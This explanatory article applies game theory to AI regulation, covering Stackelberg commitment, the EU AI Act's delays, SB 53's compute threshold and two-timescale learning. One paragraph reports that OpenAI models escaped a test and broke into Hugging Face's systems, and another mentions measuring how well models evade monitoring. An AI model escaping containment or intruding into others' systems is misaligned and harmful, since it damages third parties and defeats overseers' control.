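# Slow regulators and fast AI developers: two-timescale games, regulatory lag and rules that expire or adjust

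## What does it mean for a slow regulator to lead a fast developer?

Regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) work at very different speeds. A regulator, such as the European Commission or a national safety agency, writes rules on what AI systems may do and who is responsible for the harm they cause, and usually needs years to revise them. A developer, a company that builds AI systems, can change a model, a training method or a product in weeks or months. Researchers have studied the consequences of such differences in game theory, the mathematics of situations where one party's best choice depends on what another party chooses, and in legal and sociological work on how law copes with new technology. Game theorists generally consider it an advantage to make a move that can't be taken back, and a regulator that revises its rules once in several years closely resembles a player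 in that position. Legal scholars, however, generally describe the same regulator as having failed to keep up.

### Leaders, followers and equilibria

A *best response* is the action that serves a player best, given what the other player does. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's action is a best response to the other's. Economists use the idea mainly where players choose at the same time or without seeing each other's choice. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the *leader*, commits to an action first, and the other, the *follower*, sees it and responds. The *Stackelberg equilibrium* consists of the leader's best commitment, given how the follower will respond, and the follower's response to it. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm that could commit to a production quantity before its rival would profit from doing so.

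*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) requires that a leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the leader's commitment before choosing, so moving first is not enough to make a player the leader. In the paper's example, the leader picks Up or Down and the follower picks Left or Right. Up always earns the leader one unit more than Down. A follower who knows this plays Left, the best response to Up, and each player earns 1. If the leader can bind itself to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader earns 2 while the follower still earns 1. Merely announcing Down would not work, because once the follower had chosen Right, the leader could switch to Up and earn 3. A sensible follower would therefore ignore the announcement and play Left.

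Conitzer also shows that a leader can gain by committing to play its actions with set probabilities. If it commits to playing Down slightly more than half the time, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader's average payoff approaches 2.5. A regulator that publishes its audit rate but keeps the audit dates secret makes this kind of commitment.

### A numerical example

A small game between one regulator and one developer shows what commitment is worth. It is an illustration and comes from no published model. The developer picks a level of risk x, for instance by deciding how much testing to skip before a release. With no rule in force it would pick a level a. The regulator sets θ, a charge per unit of risk, which could stand for a fee, an expected fine or the burden of extra paperwork. The developer minimises

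½(x − a)² + θx.

Its first term is the loss from departing from its preferred level, and its second is the charge it pays. Setting the derivative x − a + θ to zero gives the best response x = a − θ: each unit of charge takes one unit off the risk. The regulator minimises

½x² + ½cθ²,

where ½x² is the harm and ½cθ² is the cost of regulating, which covers enforcement and the useful products that a heavy charge keeps off the market. The number c sets how expensive regulation is. Take a = 2 and c = 1.

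If both sides choose at the same moment, the regulator must treat x as given. A higher charge θ cannot change a choice the developer is already making, and it adds to the regulator's loss, so the regulator's best response to any x is θ = 0. The developer's best response to θ = 0 is x = 2. The Nash equilibrium is therefore θ = 0 and x = 2, where the regulator's loss is ½ × 2² = 2.

Now let the regulator commit to θ before the developer moves. It can work out that the developer will choose 2 − θ, so it minimises ½(2 − θ)² + ½θ². The derivative is zero at θ = 1. The developer responds with x = 1, and the regulator's loss falls to ½ + ½ = 1. Other commitments do worse:

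| Charge θ | Developer's response x | Harm ½x² | Cost of regulating ½θ² | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The regulator halves its loss without better information or stronger legal powers, only because the developer believes the charge will stay. That belief needs support because, once the developer has settled at x = 1, the regulator could abolish the charge, save the cost of regulating and reduce its loss to 0.5 for as long as the developer stayed there. A developer that expects this will not reduce its risk, and the outcome returns to x = 2. *Commitment* here means the ability to keep a rule in force when the regulator would, in the moment, prefer to change it.

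The leader's advantage extends well beyond this example. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that, in a broad class of games, a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it would get in the simultaneous version. When the follower has only one best response to each action, the leader can do no worse because it can always commit to its own Nash action and get the same response as in the simultaneous game. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the follower. In the example, the developer's loss rises from 0 to 1.5, of which 1 is the charge, so a developer has good reason to hope that the regulator cannot keep its commitment.

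### Two published games of AI regulation

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) was an early attempt to describe AI regulation in these terms. In its model, a firm chooses a strategy for investment, research and deployment to maximise its return, and a regulator chooses standards to minimise a loss that depends on the risks of AI and on the standards themselves. The paper leaves both objectives in general form and solves no particular case, so its contribution is its argument about who should lead. It gives the lead to firms in civil uses such as shopping recommendations, because a failed experiment does little harm and ministries cannot foresee where the technology is going. It gives the lead to the regulator in medicine, finance, driving and the military, because mistakes there can be irreversible and firms do not bear all of the harm. Above a capability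 threshold, the regulator leads whatever the use.

In the numerical example, letting the firm lead leaves the regulator with a loss of 2, no better than if both had moved at once. The regulator's best response to any fixed x is a charge of zero, so a developer that moves first can count on that and commit to x = 2. Zhang and colleagues also write as though policymakers could decide, sector by sector, who leads. By Conitzer's requirements, a regulator leads only where firms can see the rule and have no reason to expect its withdrawal, and labelling a statute "safety-critical" does not ensure either condition.

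*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models AI development as a game between a regulator and two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The firms then bargain over how to share revenue. The generalist invests in safety up to some level, the specialist adds to it or leaves it alone, and revenue rises with the final level. In the simplest version, safety is the only attribute, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

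Laufer and colleagues' central example sets all cost and revenue parameters to 1. With no rule, the product ends up with a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator then requires 0.49 from the specialist only, final safety drops to 0.49, even though the firms already exceeded that level, because the generalist can stop investing and rely on the law to make the specialist fill the gap. Suppose the firms split revenue equally. Without the rule, each contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875. With it, the generalist contributes nothing and earns 0.245, while the specialist contributes the full 0.49 and earns about 0.005. With this split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter at the bottom of the range, and a floor below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor that lowers safety exists in every game of this form in which both firms receive a share of the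 revenue.

Floors on both firms work differently. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles, and under an equal split each firm's earnings rise to 0.25. Both firms prefer this outcome but could not reach it without a rule, because the specialist moves last and would add only the 0.25 that pays for itself, whatever it had promised the generalist. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because the law binds each firm to a promise that the other can rely on. The finding depends on favourable assumptions, including that customers pay more for safer products and that penalties are strict enough to make both firms comply. The regulator in their game also has no costs or temptations of its own.

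Both papers specify the order of moves but not their speed. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the regulator sets a floor once, each firm invests once, and play ends. The regulator can't raise the floor after seeing the generalist cut back, and the generalist can't rebuild its model several times before the floor changes. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) has the same structure and is solved backward from the last firm's choice. Zhang and colleagues come closest to modeling a difference in speed. They remark that detailed rules should adapt because AI changes quickly, and they sketch an extension in which a firm takes a series of actions under a single rule. They take the length of the series as given and do not examine what happens when it grows.

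### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The legal literature is mainly about speed. It uses the term *pacing problem* for the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) traces the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who wrote in 2011 of successive waves of technical change, and gives the European Union's AI Act as a clear example. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. By the final negotiations in late 2023, large language models such as GPT-4 were in wide use, and how to treat them had become one of the most contested points in the text. Emborg sees two possible solutions, faster oversight or slower development, and notes that the second meets far more political resistance.

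Part of the delay comes from what American administrative lawyers call *ossification*. Over the decades, legislatures, courts and presidents have added cost-benefit analyses, reviews and litigation risks to rulemaking until agencies hesitate to start making a rule at all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, calls the combination of ossified procedure and fast technology catastrophic, because a rule then addresses "a world that no longer exists by the time the rule arrives." He wants legislatures to leave new technology mostly to general law instead of trying to move faster, which is an unusual remedy in this literature. Courts can apply general law, such as liability for negligence and fraud, to products nobody foresaw. Dickinson values stable law for the certainty it gives people who must plan around it. A game theorist would add that it also changes what firms choose to do.

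The pacing problem is often discussed alongside an older idea, the *Collingridge dilemma*. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can steer a technology easily while it is young, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Writers on AI policy still start from this dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) invokes it in discussing when governments should act, and in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues describe the pacing problem as compounding it.

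The Collingridge dilemma is better kept separate from the pacing problem, although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, even treats the first as a restatement of the second. The pacing problem concerns how quickly a regulator can act. Collingridge's dilemma concerns what a regulator knows, and how entrenched a technology is by the time it knows enough. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem but would still face the dilemma. In the numerical example, a regulator that has no evidence of harm leaves the charge at 0 and, without realising it, bears the full loss of 2. Suppose it waits for evidence, and by then so many businesses depend on the product that c has risen from 1 to 3. Its best commitment is now a charge of 0.5. The developer responds with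 x = 1.5, and the regulator's loss is 1.5, compared with 1 if it had acted early.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation in industrial democracies and finds that control often arrived late and then caught up. For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. The article counts this as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. It also lists the kinds of risk that regulators have handled worst, including those from diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities, which describes general-purpose AI rather well.

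*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling find that later writers on responsible innovation undervalue several of the remedies he proposed, such as keeping a range of technical options open and limiting how entrenched any one of them becomes. These writers do commonly adopt his preference for decisions that society can easily correct once an error shows up.

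That last piece of advice conflicts with the theory of commitment. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (2008), by Guillermo Caruana and Liran Einav, examines where the power to commit comes from if nobody simply assigns it. In its model, players can change their minds as often as they like, but each change lowers their payoff, and this loss lets them commit. By that reasoning, rigid procedure helps a regulator. The regulator in the numerical example gains 0.5 in the moment by abolishing its charge, so if the burden of hearings, litigation and political effort exceeds 0.5, it will keep the charge and the developer can rely on that. A regulator that followed Collingridge and made its rules easy to correct would remove the obstacle that made them credible. But the same obstacle keeps the charge at 1 after the technology has changed and 1 is no longer the right level. These effects can't be compared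 in a one-shot game, because the regulator never gets a second move.

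## How far apart are the speeds of AI developers and AI rules?

Whether a regulator gains by leaving a rule unchanged depends on how long it does so and how much else changes in the meantime. The *revision interval* (T) is the time between two revisions of a rule. The *drafting delay* (D) is the time between the evidence a rule rests on and the day the rule applies. *Drift* is change in the technology or in the firm's incentives that happens regardless of the rule. The European Union's AI Act provides a long record of T and D, and a number that California wrote into law in 2025 gives an early measure of drift.

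### Seven years for the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's Official Journal published the final law on 12 July 2024. The rules take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
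| July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes it | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply | 52 |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | 64 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 80 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | 88 |

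High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. The last two dates in the table were set by a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI). It delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices by twelve months, from August 2027 to August 2028.

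Sources disagree about when the amendment became law. Parliament's research service says that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it on 29 May 2026. Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced its final approval on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Both institutions must approve such a law, so 29 May is too early.

The Act's first revision interval, counted to that vote, was 23 months. The amendment passed quickly after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, because the old deadline of August 2026 was close. It mostly changed the timetable, but it also banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. The drafting delay for stand-alone high-risk systems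 is now at least 80 months, a minimum because the evidence behind the Act's original proposal was older than the proposal.

Work on the technical standards has also run late. A harmonised standard is a detailed specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. As the European Parliament's timeline records, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the August extension that the Commission granted in June 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the others are still in development. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards on general-purpose models. The EU gave the missing standards as one reason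 for postponing the high-risk rules.

### A new model every six weeks

Two leading AI developers released new top models in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. Both companies also have unreleased models, so these dates understate how fast they work. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of the company's models, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

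*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, identified three unreleased Anthropic models on Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026, or about one every six weeks. On Anthropic's combined index of capability tests, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, which it released that same month. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November. If Anthropic kept building a model about every six weeks, it would build about eight more before the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply.

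Developers revise their own rules quickly too. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, lists nine versions. The first revision came 13 months after the original of September 2023, but between 24 February and 8 July 2026 the company issued five versions, on average less than five weeks apart. Some of these were probably small changes, since they are numbered 3.0 to 3.4. A company that can rewrite its policy every month can keep it current, but by Caruana and Einav's reasoning a rule that is so easy to change hardly commits the company to anything.

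### How the 10²⁶ threshold aged

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is a convenient basis for a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. It also tracked capability well when the first stage of training used 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute and more compute reliably produced a stronger model, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains.

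California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

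The weakness of such a number was no secret. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already warned that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute a given capability requires, so that a fixed threshold corresponds to a rising level of risk. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

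C₀ / 6ᵗ.

The requirement falls tenfold when 6ᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months.

Other estimates suggest much slower progress. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, assumes that efficiency doubles every 16 months, so the compute needed falls tenfold in about 53 months. For each estimate, the table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed the law.

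| Date | Sixfold gain each year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| January 2027 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| January 2028 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| January 2029 | 3.0 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| January 2030 | 4.9 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The January dates are when the Department of Technology must report to the legislature on whether to update the definition (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). On the faster estimate, the threshold will have lost nine-tenths of its strength by the day the first report is due. The department can only recommend a change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but its sponsors dropped that provision to meet objections (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The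 threshold therefore stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature passes another law.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold, in some cases far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress.

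In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter noted that "most" could still leave Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, above the threshold, in which case SB 53 still covers them. The threshold was also high from the start. In March 2025, almost seven months before Newsom signed the law, Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) that its Sonnet 3.7 model was not a 10²⁶ model, though it expected later ones to be much bigger. The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. If the operations needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, one that needed 10²⁶ then would have needed only about 3 × 10²⁴ by the time California adopted the number. Some of the gap that McCandlish described in 2026 therefore already existed when the law began.

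In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a compute threshold alone. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as largely a way of collecting evidence about AI risks for future policy. When a capable model falls below the threshold, the state therefore also loses information it would need to write a better rule.

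### Would a lower threshold last?

Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called its threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. In June 2026, its *Advanced AI Framework* proposed a lower threshold for a US federal law (Anthropic, 2026). The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

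At Ho and colleagues' rate, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. By January 2027, a threshold of 10²⁵ would correspond to roughly the same capabilities as 10²⁶ did when Newsom signed SB 53, and the compute needed to reach those capabilities would keep falling sixfold each year. The framework says that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. It calls for a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

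David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He pointed out that leading models use around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times as many. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's version would exempt most small firms, but the objection is a strong one against a rule that relies on compute alone. The number of models above any fixed threshold is also growing as developers spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Act already uses that threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. A fixed threshold can therefore catch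 ordinary models from developers with large budgets while missing dangerous ones from developers with good algorithms.

Some gains in capability do not involve training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish gains from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, gains from the tools and software built around it, and gains from restricted assets such as classified data. In one example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. A measure of training compute would not capture this gain, even if a legislature updated it often.

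Pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed as the basis for common limits among developers, has a similar defect. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because the later stage of training had improved. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more later training. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work on new models AI already does.

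### The case that the AI Act kept up

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes Emborg's view that the AI Act is a clear case of the pacing problem. Uuk accepts that the 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models but argues that the EU noticed the gap early and filled it before adopting the law.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where Uuk is head of European policy, raised the problem in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested treating general-purpose systems separately, and France pursued the idea in 2022. By the end of 2022 the member states had agreed on some duties for providers. Parliament added tiered rules for the underlying models in June 2023, and negotiators combined the two positions in December.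 Uuk's institute helped shape these provisions, so Uuk has an interest in their reputation, but that does not affect the order of the dates.

The sequence supports Uuk's claim that European legislators could learn while they were drafting, but they were still slow. The new duties applied 48 months after the warning of August 2021, and the Commission could enforce them only after 60 months. The EU was also lucky that ChatGPT arrived while the bill was still open, so legislators could add a chapter to a text they were already rewriting. If it had arrived after July 2024, they would have had to amend a law in force, as California now must if it wants a different threshold.

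Uuk's second argument is that the EU left much of the detail for general-purpose models out of the Act and put it in a voluntary Code of Practice, which it can update without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which came out in July 2025. The Commission can also amend some of the Act's provisions, including the compute threshold. Measuring T by the dates of legislation alone therefore makes the EU look slower than it is.

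### What the dates leave out

Release dates also give a misleading picture of how fast developers move. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that outsiders can't see what goes on inside the companies, and it proposes to publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Without such data, anyone who compares the pace of rules with the pace of releases can count only the products that companies choose to sell.

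Even a complete list of models would not show how much each one changed. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. More recent measures give conflicting results. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while progress on measures of what the models could do had not sped up nearly as much. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that how fast frontier models appear to improve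 depends partly on how much compute testers let them use.

A long delay does not always do much damage. A rule against discrimination in hiring software may be as useful after seven years as when it was drafted, whereas a compute threshold can lose most of its meaning in 15 months. The damage depends on how much the thing a rule refers to changes during T and D, which varies between provisions of the same law.

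Finally, a regulator cannot learn from dates alone why a developer changed course. A company might train a model with just under 10²⁶ operations to avoid SB 53, or because better algorithms had made a larger run unnecessary. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold, which would bring more of its own models under the law, suggests the second explanation in its case. In the numerical example, the developer's response x = a − θ already includes avoidance. Better algorithms would change a, and a regulator that had chosen its charge for the old value of a would be committed to the wrong charge.

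## Does moving slowly make the regulator the leader?

In a Stackelberg game the regulator moves once and the developer responds once. Real regulators and developers keep adjusting. The EU has already amended the AI Act, and developers replace their models several times a year. After many rounds, the numerical example could end at its Stackelberg equilibrium, where the charge is 1 and the regulator's loss is 1, or at its Nash equilibrium, where there is no charge and the loss is 2. Researchers who study learning in games have shown that the slower player can end up as the leader, but only if it takes account of how the faster player responds. A slow regulator that ignores the developer's response still reaches the Nash equilibrium, but takes longer to get there.

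### Two step sizes

In *two-timescale dynamics*, two players both adapt, but one adapts so much faster that it has nearly settled before the other moves. Mathematicians analyse such processes with *stochastic approximation*, a method for finding the lowest point of a function from noisy measurements. The method repeatedly measures the slope and takes a small step downhill, with steps that shrink over time so that the noise averages out. The two-timescale version links two such searches and makes the steps of one shrink faster than those of the other.

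Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, applied this method to a leader and a follower. With the regulator as leader and the developer as follower, their update equations are

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − αₖ(G + noise)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − βₖ(g + noise).

Here k counts the updates, and αₖ and βₖ are the step sizes of the regulator and the developer. The term g is the slope of the developer's loss as it changes its own risk, which is x − 2 + θ in the numerical example. The term G is the slope of the regulator's loss as it changes the charge, including the effect of the developer's response. The step sizes must satisfy

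Σαₖ = Σβₖ = ∞, Σαₖ² and Σβₖ² finite, and αₖ/βₖ → 0.

Because the sums are infinite, neither player runs out of steps before it reaches its destination. Because the sums of squares are finite, the accumulated noise stays limited. The last condition makes the regulator ever slower relative to the developer. Steps of 1/k for the regulator and 1/k^0.6 for the developer meet all of them:

| Update k | Regulator's step αₖ | Developer's step βₖ | Ratio αₖ/βₖ |
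|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.025 |

Late in the process, the charge barely changes in the time the developer takes to settle on its best response. To the regulator, the developer therefore always seems to be at its best response, x = 2 − θ. As the regulator adjusts the charge, it moves through pairs of a charge and the best response to it, which are the same pairs a Stackelberg leader chooses from.

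Fiez and colleagues also assume that slopes change smoothly, that the noise averages zero and that the developer would settle on a single response to any fixed charge. Then the process converges with probability one to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough. From farther away, the players may settle at a stable point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, or cycle without settling. The numerical example is easier than most games because both losses are bowl-shaped and there is only one equilibrium, which the process reaches from any starting point. Shrinking steps also suit a problem that stays the same, because if the developer's preferred risk kept changing, a regulator whose steps had shrunk to almost nothing could not follow it.

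### What a slow regulator has to count

The result depends on the term G. When the regulator changes the charge, its loss changes directly, because a higher charge costs more to run, and indirectly, because the developer changes its risk. The *partial derivative* counts only the direct effect, and the *total derivative* counts both. In the numerical example, the regulator's loss is ½x² + ½cθ², so the partial derivative is cθ. The indirect effect is the slope of the regulator's loss in x, which is x, multiplied by the change in the developer's risk per unit of charge, which is −1. The total derivative is therefore

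cθ − x.

Suppose c = 1 and the charge and the risk are both 1, their values at the Stackelberg equilibrium. The total derivative is 0, so a regulator that follows it keeps the charge at 1. The partial derivative is 1, so a regulator that follows it cuts the charge. The developer responds by taking more risk, but the regulator doesn't account for this response and keeps cutting until the charge is 0 and the risk is 2.

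Moving more slowly does not change the outcome. Let one unit of time be the time the developer needs to close about 63 per cent of the gap between its current risk and its best response, and let τ be the regulator's speed as a multiple of the developer's. If the regulator follows the partial derivative, its charge falls in proportion to e^(−τt). With τ = 0.1, the charge halves about every seven units of time. After 23 units the charge is 0.1 and the risk is about 1.9. The regulator gradually removes the charge to save the cost of regulating once the developer has complied. An agency does the same if it reviews a rule by comparing its cost with today's accident rate and forgets that the rule helps keep that rate low.

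An experiment with people produced a similar result. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked 20 participants to make a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or touching the screen. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on both the participant's action and a machine's hidden action. The machine adjusted its action by following the partial derivative of its own cost at one of seven speeds. When the machine was slowest, the results matched the Nash equilibrium, so slowness did not make it the leader. When it was fastest, they matched the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader, and the participants' costs were lower.

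The participants could lead without knowing anything about the machine's cost. When the machine was fast, the bar showed them their own cost after the machine had reacted, so their trial and error accounted for the reaction. Chasnov and colleagues note that the outcome would not have shifted if the humans had also followed their partial derivatives, because changing the speeds would then not move the points where both players stop.

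Moving slowly is enough to make a player the leader in a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved this for players who both follow partial derivatives. Once the follower is faster than the leader by some finite factor, the process can settle at a point only if that point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. When the follower has settled, a small change in its action no longer affects its own payoff, so it doesn't affect the leader's payoff either, which is the same number with the sign reversed. The indirect effect is therefore zero, and the leader's partial and total derivatives agree.

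In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use this property to train AI models. One language model writes a response, and a second, faster-learning model writes an alternative chosen to make a panel of automated judges disagree. The researchers prove that in a simplified version of this zero-sum game, the two models approach a single equilibrium at a geometric rate.

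A regulator and a developer are not in a zero-sum game. At the developer's best response in the numerical example, a little more risk makes almost no difference to the developer, but each extra unit adds x to the regulator's loss. The indirect effect is the regulator's only reason to charge anything. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Martinez, Lu and colleagues (2025) split a game-playing program into a slow leader, which estimates the value of actions, and a fast follower, which interprets what is on the screen. They leave the indirect effect out of the leader's updates because it takes a lot of computation, and they report better performance than the standard design. The omission probably does little harm there because both parts serve the same goal of accurate estimates, whereas a regulator and a developer have no such common goal.

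### What happens at similar speeds

Suppose now that the regulator counts the response correctly but is not much slower than the developer. With c = 1, the two adjust according to

dx/dt = −(x − 2 + θ)

dθ/dt = −τ(θ − x).

Both rates are zero only at θ = 1 and x = 1. To see how the players get there, assume that their distances from this point change in proportion to e^(λt). Substituting this into the equations gives

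λ² + (1 + τ)λ + 2τ = 0.

The path approaches the equilibrium without circling if λ is real and spirals toward it if λ is complex. λ is complex when (1 + τ)² < 8τ, or τ² − 6τ + 1 < 0, which holds for τ between 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17 and 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83. A smooth approach therefore needs a regulator roughly six times slower than the developer. The table shows the path for several speeds when both players start at the Nash equilibrium, with θ = 0 and x = 2.

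| Regulator's speed τ | Highest charge on the way | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | Rises smoothly to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | Spirals in |
| 1 | 1.21 | Spirals in |
| 3 | 1.45 | Spirals in |
| 10 | 1.69 | Overshoots once, then falls back to 1 |

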